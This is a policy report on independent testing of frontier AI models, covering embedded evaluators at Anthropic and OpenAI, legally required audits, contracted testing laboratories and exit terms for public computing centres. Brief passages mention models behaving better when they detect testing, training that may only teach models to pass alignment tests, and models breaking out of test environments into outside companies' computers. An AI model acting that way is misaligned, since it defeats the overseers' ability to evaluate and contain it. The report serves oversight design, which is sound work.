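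In the EU, the European Commission holds the legal power over the most capable models. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint outside experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. The voluntary arrangements in Britain and America give no such powers.

States also publish testing software. In 2024, AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit for running tests on language models, which it has maintained with volunteers and an outside group, Meridian Labs. If ministers cut the institute's budget, anyone could still copy the code, but somebody would have to keep adapting it to new models. The free software project llama.cpp had trouble funding that kind of work.

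### Evaluators inside the companies

Private testers have recently gained access that used to be very rare. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR staff work in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

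Apollo Research, another testing group, explained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why outside testers want to work on site. External tests usually examined a model's final version, shortly before its public release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time. The danger also depends on things a tester can't see from outside, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. A model that can tell it is being tested may also behave better than usual.

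The new access soon led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it printed a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

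*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but the review drew only on the company's own internal risk report, so there was less to remove. Sixteen days later, METR had better rights and much deeper access, yet lost most of its best evidence to redactions. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence. It matters more whether anyone outside the company can see the evidence withheld from the public.

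METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, METR, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI can ask for redactions and for delays to publication. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that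 its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training versions, data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publishing | Company can require redactions | Company can request redactions; it must confirm what employees said unless Apollo can establish it independently | Company can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
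| What the testers may disclose anyway | That redactions happened and whether they mattered | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of these limits, because Apollo argues that the danger may arise before release. Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of the company's managers, but it is not a regulator.

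In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of testers but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contractor's, because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fails on the most important point, because a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected in September that METR had too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed the ties, including an office building shared with some AI company employees. The details of the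 embedded arrangement came out a month after Gyges wrote, and the right to publish without a veto answers part of the complaint, but not the objection about authority.

Money is less of a problem than one might expect, because private donors are evidently willing to pay for good testers, though they can also stop. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and computing credits, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In August METR reported commitments of about $71 million over six months, seven times CAISSI's annual budget.

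### Audits that the law requires

Illinois has written safety requirements for large AI developers into law rather than relying on promises. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The act requires large developers to report on the risks of their models and, from 2028, to have their safety practices independently audited every year. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, noted its broad support in the legislature.

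An audit of safety practices mostly checks whether a company did what it said it would do. An auditor might confirm that the company tested on schedule whether its AI would help with biological weapons, without finding out whether the tests were any good. Such audits are still useful, because a company that has to show its records each year will find it harder to skip steps unnoticed.

The law may change before its first audit. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives to override state AI laws for three years. If Congress passed it in 2027 and it covered audits, the first Illinois audits could slip to about 2030.

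Auditors also need standard claims to check and settled methods for checking them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. For now, an auditor's approval could give the public more confidence than the science supports.

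### Which parts of the work can move

A government thinking about handing over its evaluation facility should look at the work piece by piece.

Routine tests, which have an agreed method that a second laboratory could repeat with the same result, are the easiest to hand over. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a joint exercise, run in those two months, in which several companies shared their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals. The companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could publish it, but a state that paid for such an exercise could set other terms. Software like Inspect can also be handed over, if the money for its upkeep goes with it.

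Other parts are hard to hand over, for different reasons.

- Legal access. A private tester gets in by contract, and the company can decline to renew. Only a law can make a developer open its doors, and the power to use that law has to stay with a public authority, even if the people who go through the door work for someone else.
- Classified tests. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the right answer, which is a state secret. A cleared contractor can do this, as contractors at America's weapons laboratories have for decades, but a state can't put such work on the open market.
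- Secret test sets. A laboratory that loses its contract will still remember the questions, so the state would have to pay for new ones at every change of operator.
- The power to publish. METR and Transluce hold it under contracts full of exceptions. CAISSI is part of the government and has stopped using it. Neither ownership nor a contract protects publication very well, so a law should require it.
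- Emergency testing. Transluce agreed its pilot in mid-November for a start in early December, after OpenAI had approved each member of the team. When a model does something alarming on a Saturday, the testers need to have their clearance and equipment already. Someone has to pay them for the quiet weeks as well.

Whoever does the testing also needs strict security duties, because in 2026 models broke out of test environments and into outside companies' computers. Attackers also target the testers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes that no sensitive information got out, and treated both as near-misses. A laboratory that holds unreleased models and a list of their weaknesses would be a much more attractive target.

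### Three designs

The first design is a permanent state body, which would be AISI with a statutory basis. The second is a small state office that holds the legal powers and hires a laboratory to do the testing. In the third, the state accredits private testers, and developers buy tests from them. The entries in the table are judgements.

| | Permanent state body | State office with contracted laboratory | Accredited market |
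| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence from developers | Good if taxes pay for it | Good if the office picks and pays the laboratory | Poor while developers choose their testers |
| Pay | Usually limited by civil service rules | The laboratory sets its own | Market rates |
| Political interference | Ministers control staff and publication | Ministers can end the contract but not edit a report | Low |
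| Capture by industry | Through gifts, access and jobs | Through a small social circle | Through repeat business |

A **permanent state body** can hold secrets and keep people on call, and AISI is decent evidence that one can attract good staff. CAISI is evidence that such a body can suffer when a government takes too little interest in it, or too much. Developers could also capture it without bribery. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, as part of the plan in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The laboratory is separate from AISI, but the maximum is more than twice AISI's implied annual budget, and a government that has accepted that much help from two developers may be reluctant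 to publish harsh findings about either.

An **accredited market** would grow fastest. If ten companies need testing in the same month, ten laboratories can do it, and they can set their own salaries. Its weakness is that companies would choose their own testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims about AI now rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select. When manufacturers paid BRE to test cladding, its staff coached them on how to pass.

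The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. This would remove the worst incentive, since testers would no longer need to please the developers who now hire them. But the problem Cotra describes would remain. An accreditor needs a standard, and if the methods aren't settled, accreditation will tend to certify paperwork. It could also lock evaluators into 2026 methods while the models keep changing.

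A **state office with a contracted laboratory** keeps the work that can't be handed over and contracts out the rest. The office demands access, keeps the classified work, owns the test sets and receives the unredacted report, while the laboratory hires the testers, pays them properly and runs the tests. This solves the most awkward problem in the METR arrangement, where the company is the only party besides the evaluator to have seen the evidence. The company could still protect its trade secrets from rivals. The AI Act already allows something close to this, because the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

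There are good objections to it. If the office has ten generalists and the laboratory has eighty specialists, the laboratory will in practice decide what the office thinks. CHAPS Co was responsible for risks in a system that it couldn't examine, and an office without technical staff would have the same trouble even with full legal access. There may also be few bidders. METR doesn't need the money and might not want a government client, and most other people who can do this work know each other and the developers. The state would have to choose from this small group, and would face the same group again five years later.

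### The case for a contracted laboratory

On balance, the state office with a contracted laboratory looks best, mainly because it fails less badly than the other options. A hostile minister can wreck a state body in a few months by leaving its top job empty, but a contracted laboratory would go on testing and publishing until its contract ran out, even if the minister refused to renew it. A market can fail for years without anyone noticing, because a lenient pass looks the same as a deserved one until something goes wrong. This judgement is an inference from fields such as measurement and food analysis, where methods are far more settled, and nobody has yet run AI testing this way for long enough to show that it works.

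The laboratory should be a non-profit that sells nothing to AI developers. Its money should come from a charge on all large developers, set by formula like the fee Inmarsat pays its overseer. The sums are small. To use invented figures, if 80 testers cost $400,000 a year each with overheads, and computing adds $18 million, the total would be $50 million a year, or $10 million each for five developers. Cost would become a serious objection only if these figures were too low by a factor of ten or more.

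Britain shouldn't break up AISI to fit this scheme. Most of the scientists who left the Forensic Science Service when it closed didn't come back, and AI testers have better job offers. Britain could instead move the whole team into a state-owned company, like the one that now runs the National Physical Laboratory, and keep a few technical staff in the ministry to hold the legal powers. But the move would gain little until Britain passes a law on access, because an arm's-length laboratory with no right of access would depend on developers even more than AISI does now.

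In the United States, the urgent step is to pass the bill that would establish the centre in law, with an adequate budget. Ten million dollars would barely cover its office costs and would not pay for a laboratory.

Several things would change this choice. If two laboratories could test the same model separately and regularly reach the same result, that kind of test should go to a market of accredited laboratories, which would be cheaper and quicker. This shift would probably come first for narrow questions, such as whether a model can exploit a known type of software fault. If no credible laboratory independent of developers bid for the work, the state would have to employ the testers itself and accept the political risk. If a government had a record of burying findings, the office shouldn't be in a ministry, and a body that answers to the legislature would be safer.

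The case for forcing AI companies to admit outside evaluators would also be weaker if the companies kept granting access after unfavourable findings. For example, METR might publish a finding that stops Anthropic from making a profitable release, and Anthropic might renew METR's access anyway. Even if that happened two or three times, someone would still have to test any company that never let evaluators in voluntarily.

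## How should the end date, the continuing duties and the power to take back control be written?

The wording of the exit terms matters because a contracted testing laboratory can publish awkward findings only until its contract ends, and the buyer of a computing centre owes only the safety duties written down before the sale.

### Three ways to end state control

A state can leave on a fixed date, when a measurable condition is met, or after a periodic review. A review needs a default outcome in case nobody acts.

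A fixed date is the easiest to write, but a legislature can keep moving it. The US tax credit for company research was officially temporary, and Congress extended it ten times between 1996 and 2015 before making it permanent. *Nothing is Certain Except Death and Taxes* (Chang, 2024) found that the share prices of firms that received the credit barely moved when Congress took up and passed each extension, which implies that investors had already put the odds of an extension at 95% or more. Sallie Mae, the student lender, kept to its date for leaving government sponsorship because it wanted to leave.

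A condition suits safety better than a fixed date because it can delay the handover until the new operator is ready. But someone has to decide whether the condition is met. In Australia a minister decided this for the state broadband network, and a minister who wants the money from a sale is a poor judge of readiness.

Texas law sets a date on which each state agency ends unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Report to the 89th Legislature* (2025). Before that date, the agency evaluates itself, the commission's staff do their own analysis, and the commission holds hearings and recommends what to do.

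The default matters because it is much easier to block a bill than to pass one. Under a sunset law, an agency's supporters need a bill to save it, whereas normally its critics would need one to abolish it. The supporters therefore have to listen to legislators they could otherwise ignore. In 2025 the Texas legislature did not pass a bill to save the state's Lottery Commission. The commission ended, and a separate law moved the lottery to another department.

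### What sunset laws achieved

Daniels reports in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* that 36 states adopted sunset laws from 1976 onwards and that 12 later repealed or suspended them. By 1989 the laws had ended more than 325 public bodies. Florida had abolished 90 and created 104.

In *Sunset Legislation in the States*, Baugus and Bose (2015) counted 505 later reviews in 11 states. Legislatures ended 21% of the bodies and laws they reviewed, but most of the ones they ended were in Ohio, which reviews many small committees. Without Ohio, the figure is about 11%. Each review took several hundred to several thousand hours of staff time.

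Supporters say sunset reviews pay for themselves. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* claims a return of $17 for every dollar spent since 1985, though the commission is assessing its own work. A doctoral study cited by Baugus and Bose found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that adopting a sunset law raised a state's income per person by about 27% within ten years. That is too large to believe, and the estimate falls considerably when the researchers drop poorly matched states. Its finding that the gains fade after about five years is more plausible, because agencies learn how to get through a review.

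Baugus and Bose expected to find legislators using the threat of closure to extract favours from interest groups, but found only weak evidence of it. Few people lobby hard over whether to close a massage board, but more do when more money is at stake. Americans for Tax Fairness' *Corporate Lobbying on Tax Extenders and the GE Loophole* counted 1,359 lobbyists working on expiring federal tax breaks in less than three years. Kysar (2011), a legal critic of temporary laws, argues that such laws let interest groups gain more and make planning harder for everyone.

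Well-organised groups also tend to survive reviews. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation, including watchmaking and inspecting eggs against a light. Sunset committees had recommended ending other licences, but legislators did nothing. Thornton and Timmons blame lobbying by the licensed professions and the cost of the reviews.

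For AI infrastructure, this suggests using opposite defaults for the spending and the safety duties. A programme that buys chips has users and suppliers who will argue for it, so it can end unless the legislature renews it. A duty to admit safety testers has hardly any organised supporters, so it should continue until the legislature replaces it. If it expired every five years unless renewed, the operator could end it by delaying one bill. No study of sunset laws has tested this approach, but it follows from the same reasoning about who must act.

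### What happened when private finance contracts ended

The best evidence on the end of long contracts comes from Britain's Private Finance Initiative (PFI). Under a PFI contract, a private company finances, builds and maintains an asset such as a school or road for 25 to 30 years in return for regular payments. The public body then usually takes the asset back.

The National Audit Office's *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020) surveyed the public bodies responsible for 107 contracts that had ended or would end within seven years, and 75 replied. Half kept no register of the assets. About 55% said they needed to know more about the assets' condition, and 35% lacked the access rights to monitor maintenance properly. Of the nine that had already taken assets back, four were unhappy with what they received.

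The companies had a reason to neglect repairs in the last few years of a contract. They could pass the money they saved to investors, and the public body had few ways to recover it once the contract ended. The two sides were also badly matched, since 182 public bodies had only one contract each, while ten investors owned more than half of all the contracts. A ministry selling its only AI centre to an international cloud company would be in a similar position.

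Most of the public bodies thought they had started preparing early enough, and 57% had begun more than four years ahead. Official guidance recommends starting seven years ahead. The government has since published much more advice, including the Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *PFI Expiry Health Check Learnings Report 20/21*, which drew on 52 reviews of individual contracts. This advice has had limited effect, and the National Audit Office wrote in *Lessons learned* (2025) that "much remains unchanged".

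The Public Accounts Committee's *Government's use of private finance for infrastructure* (2025) traced some of the problems to the original design, which relied on companies to check and report their own performance. The committee found that they rarely did. In December 2025 the company maintaining 88 schools in Stoke-on-Trent went into voluntary liquidation with repairs outstanding. The council had to find about £3.5 million for the repairs, after paying more than £400 million over the life of the contract, according to Burton's *PFI*.

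The consultancy Grant Thornton's *Moving the PPP conversation from contract expiry to new endeavours* is more optimistic. It concludes that the vast majority of the ten contracts due to end in 2025 went well, because only one or two made bad headlines. This is weak evidence, since problems such as a worn-out school boiler rarely make the news, but the worst cases do get most of the attention.

### Powers for when an operator fails

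A step-in right lets the state take over temporarily without ending the contract. Most PFI contracts let the public body deduct payments, then send escalating warnings, and some let it step in after repeated breaches, according to Anthony Collins' *Preparing for a smooth and compliant PFI handback*. The Treasury's standard wording for these contracts also lets the public body act if it reasonably believes there is a serious risk to health, safety or the environment. This applies even if the contractor has done nothing wrong, in which case the public body keeps paying. An AI contract needs the same right so that officials can act on suspicion.

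A continuity plan sets out how a service would keep going if its supplier collapsed. The outsourcing company Carillion failed in 2018 while working on public hospitals and schools, and the UK government responded with new rules on supplier failure in its Sourcing Playbook, the guidance for departments buying services. Suppliers of critical services are expected to give officials the information they would need in a collapse. Inmarsat's agreement with its overseer, IMSO, adds a useful step by requiring the company to rehearse its plans with IMSO present.

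Special administration is a form of insolvency in which the administrator's first duty is to keep the service running, whereas an ordinary administrator tries to rescue the company or get the best result for its creditors. Under section 115 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, the administrator of a failed British payment operator must keep the payment system "efficient and effective". The Act also limits what anyone other than the Bank of England can do when such an operator fails. The UK government's *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill* (2013) briefing explained that the regime also covers threatened insolvency.

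Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported that nobody had yet used this regime, because no operator it covers had failed. The Bank took over CHAPS with the owners' agreement. A similar law for computing centres would need a second objective, because an administrator whose only objective was to keep the machines running could do so without logs or testers.

### Paying for oversight afterwards

A levy is a charge on the companies that the overseer supervises. Its revenue can grow with the industry, but the companies will lobby for a lower rate, and a finance ministry can keep part of the proceeds. Revenue also falls if a large payer goes bankrupt.

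An endowment is a lump sum set aside at the handover. A team of 12 testers at €200,000 each would cost €2.4 million a year. If investments return 3% a year above inflation, €80 million would pay for the team indefinitely, and about €20.5 million would pay for ten years. The main risk is that testers' salaries rise faster than prices, which seems likely in AI. A government could also pass a law to take back the remaining money.

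A budget line is the most flexible source of funding and the easiest to cut, because the ministry can simply allocate less the following year. It can work for a body with powerful users, but safety testers have few such users, and their successes are hard to see.

A levy backed by a reserve of three years' pay would probably be the most robust arrangement. The reserve would cost €7.2 million for this team. A hostile government could still abolish the levy, but the testers could keep working for three years, long enough for an election in many countries.

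### A seven-year timetable

Suppose a country opens a public centre with 6,000 GPUs and these 12 testers, and plans to hand it to a private operator at the end of the seventh year. The state will keep the land, the building and the power connection. The operator will run the centre through a company that does nothing else. The testers will move to a separate non-profit laboratory. A small public office, independent of the ministry that built the centre, will keep the legal powers.

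Seven years is the recommended time to prepare for the end of a PFI contract, which lasts a generation. Here the state operates the infrastructure for only seven years, so preparation starts on the first day.

| Year | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The founding law sets the conditions for transfer, the default and the triggers for return. Staff start an asset register and record every job in a published format. |
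| 2 | An outside auditor checks the register and a sample of the records. |
| 3 | The office publishes a draft of the transfer contract for comment. |
| 4 | Bidders quote one price with the safety duties and one without. The state chooses an operator. |
| 5 | The state replaces the chips, and the operator's engineers start working alongside the public staff. |
| 6 | Both sides keep logs and hold working stop controls for six months. A weekend rehearsal follows. |
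| 7 | The office takes a full copy of the records, tests the conditions and, if they are met, approves the transfer. |

During the rehearsal the public staff step back, and the office, without warning, orders the operator to stop a dummy job. On the second day the state tests whether it can take the centre back. The rehearsal is meant to find hidden faults early, as the NSFNET rehearsal did.

The law sets four conditions for the transfer.

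- The operator stops ten dummy jobs, at times it doesn't know in advance, within 15 minutes each.
- The two sets of logs agree on every large job and on 300 smaller ones chosen at random. If none of the 300 is missing or wrong, the office can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the small jobs are.
- The laboratory has filled at least ten of its 12 posts, and the three-year reserve is in the bank.
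- The office can search its copy of the records without the operator's help.

If the office hasn't approved all four by the end of year 7, the state keeps the centre for another year and seeks approval again. If it fails again, the sale lapses. This default prevents a ministry in a hurry from completing the handover by ignoring the conditions.

After the transfer, the state can take control back temporarily or permanently. The office can take over the controls for up to 30 days if the operator ignores an order to stop a job, shuts out the testers, or runs something the office reasonably suspects is dangerous. If the suspicion proves wrong, the state pays the operator for the lost business. The centre returns to the state permanently if the operator gives cause for a second takeover within a year, becomes insolvent, or changes owner without consent.

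When the state takes the machines back permanently, it pays their depreciated value, less the cost of overdue repairs. If the new chips cost €150 million and lose a fifth of that each year, taking them back after three years would cost up to €60 million. The contract should let the state pay in instalments, because a finance minister who can't find €60 million at once may play down a serious breach to avoid the payment.

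### Three shocks

In the first case, the operator becomes insolvent two years after the handover. The state owns the site, so nobody can evict the centre, and the office has its own copy of the records up to the previous day. But a contract alone may not be enough, because lenders may have a claim on the chips and a court may delay the return while it decides who gets what. The country would need a special administration law in place by the day of the transfer. It would also need cash for electricity and wages in the first few months, or the office might have to switch off the machines even if it won its legal case. The operator could deposit this money at the start.

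In the second, a foreign company buys the operator's parent. A clause that covers only a sale of the centre would miss this takeover, because the operator and its contracts stay the same, so the law has to cover changes of ultimate owner. The office should have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to check for specific dangers such as access to job records or model weights, and the buyer should get no access during it. In an EU country, a general veto over foreign buyers would probably be unlawful. The design is weakest if the purchase goes through and the buyer's government later makes secret demands on the buyer. The office could take over the controls on suspicion, but it might never hear about the demands.

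The safety duties are hardest to protect when the government changes. A minister who dislikes them can remove them without breaking the contract, by agreeing with the operator to change it, and the operator will welcome that. The founding law should therefore require that the office consent to any change in the duties and that the change be published 90 days before it takes effect. The government could still repeal the law, as the Australian case showed. It would have to do so in public, while the testers were still paid and able to explain what the country was losing, though that may not be enough to save the duties.

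A government might also be too keen to take the centre back, for example to give it to a company it favours. This is a good reason to leave the decision to the office and let the operator appeal to a court, as long as the office keeps the controls until the court rules.

### Objections

Some of these conditions will deter buyers, and the state will probably get a lower price in return for keeping oversight. Vague powers deter buyers more than strict ones, because a bidder can put a price on a 30-day takeover with compensation but not on a power that a minister can use at will. The right of return also discourages investment, because an operator that expects to lose the centre will stop investing in it, as PFI companies did near the end of their contracts. Paying for well-kept machines and deducting for neglected ones reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If no acceptable bidder comes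 forward, the state keeps the centre, which it already knows how to run.

*The duties will become outdated.* The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes how Oxford University made students swear from 1264 never to be reconciled with Henry Symeonis. Oxford dropped the oath in 1827, when nobody knew why it existed. An archivist later found that Symeonis had murdered a student. A duty to log jobs on chips of a certain type could become meaningless much faster. The law should state the purpose, such as letting testers find any large training run within a day, and leave the technical measures to a schedule that the office revises every two or three years. The old measures should stay in force until the office agrees new ones. This may waste some effort on outdated measures, but it avoids a gap that may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

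*The state will lose the skill to step in.* This is the strongest of the three objections. About a quarter of the public bodies in the 2020 PFI survey lacked the skills to manage even a planned ending, and 60% intended to hire consultants. Officials who haven't worked on a GPU cluster for five years can't run one in an emergency. The office could keep three or four engineers, send them to work at the centre for part of each year, and repeat the takeover rehearsal annually. It could also pay a university computing centre a retainer to supply a crew at short notice.

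Even so, the state could probably only stop jobs, protect the records and keep the power on until another operator arrived. That is enough for safety, and the law shouldn't promise users more. If a country can't afford even the engineers and the retainer, its step-in right has little practical value, and it should keep the centre or close it.
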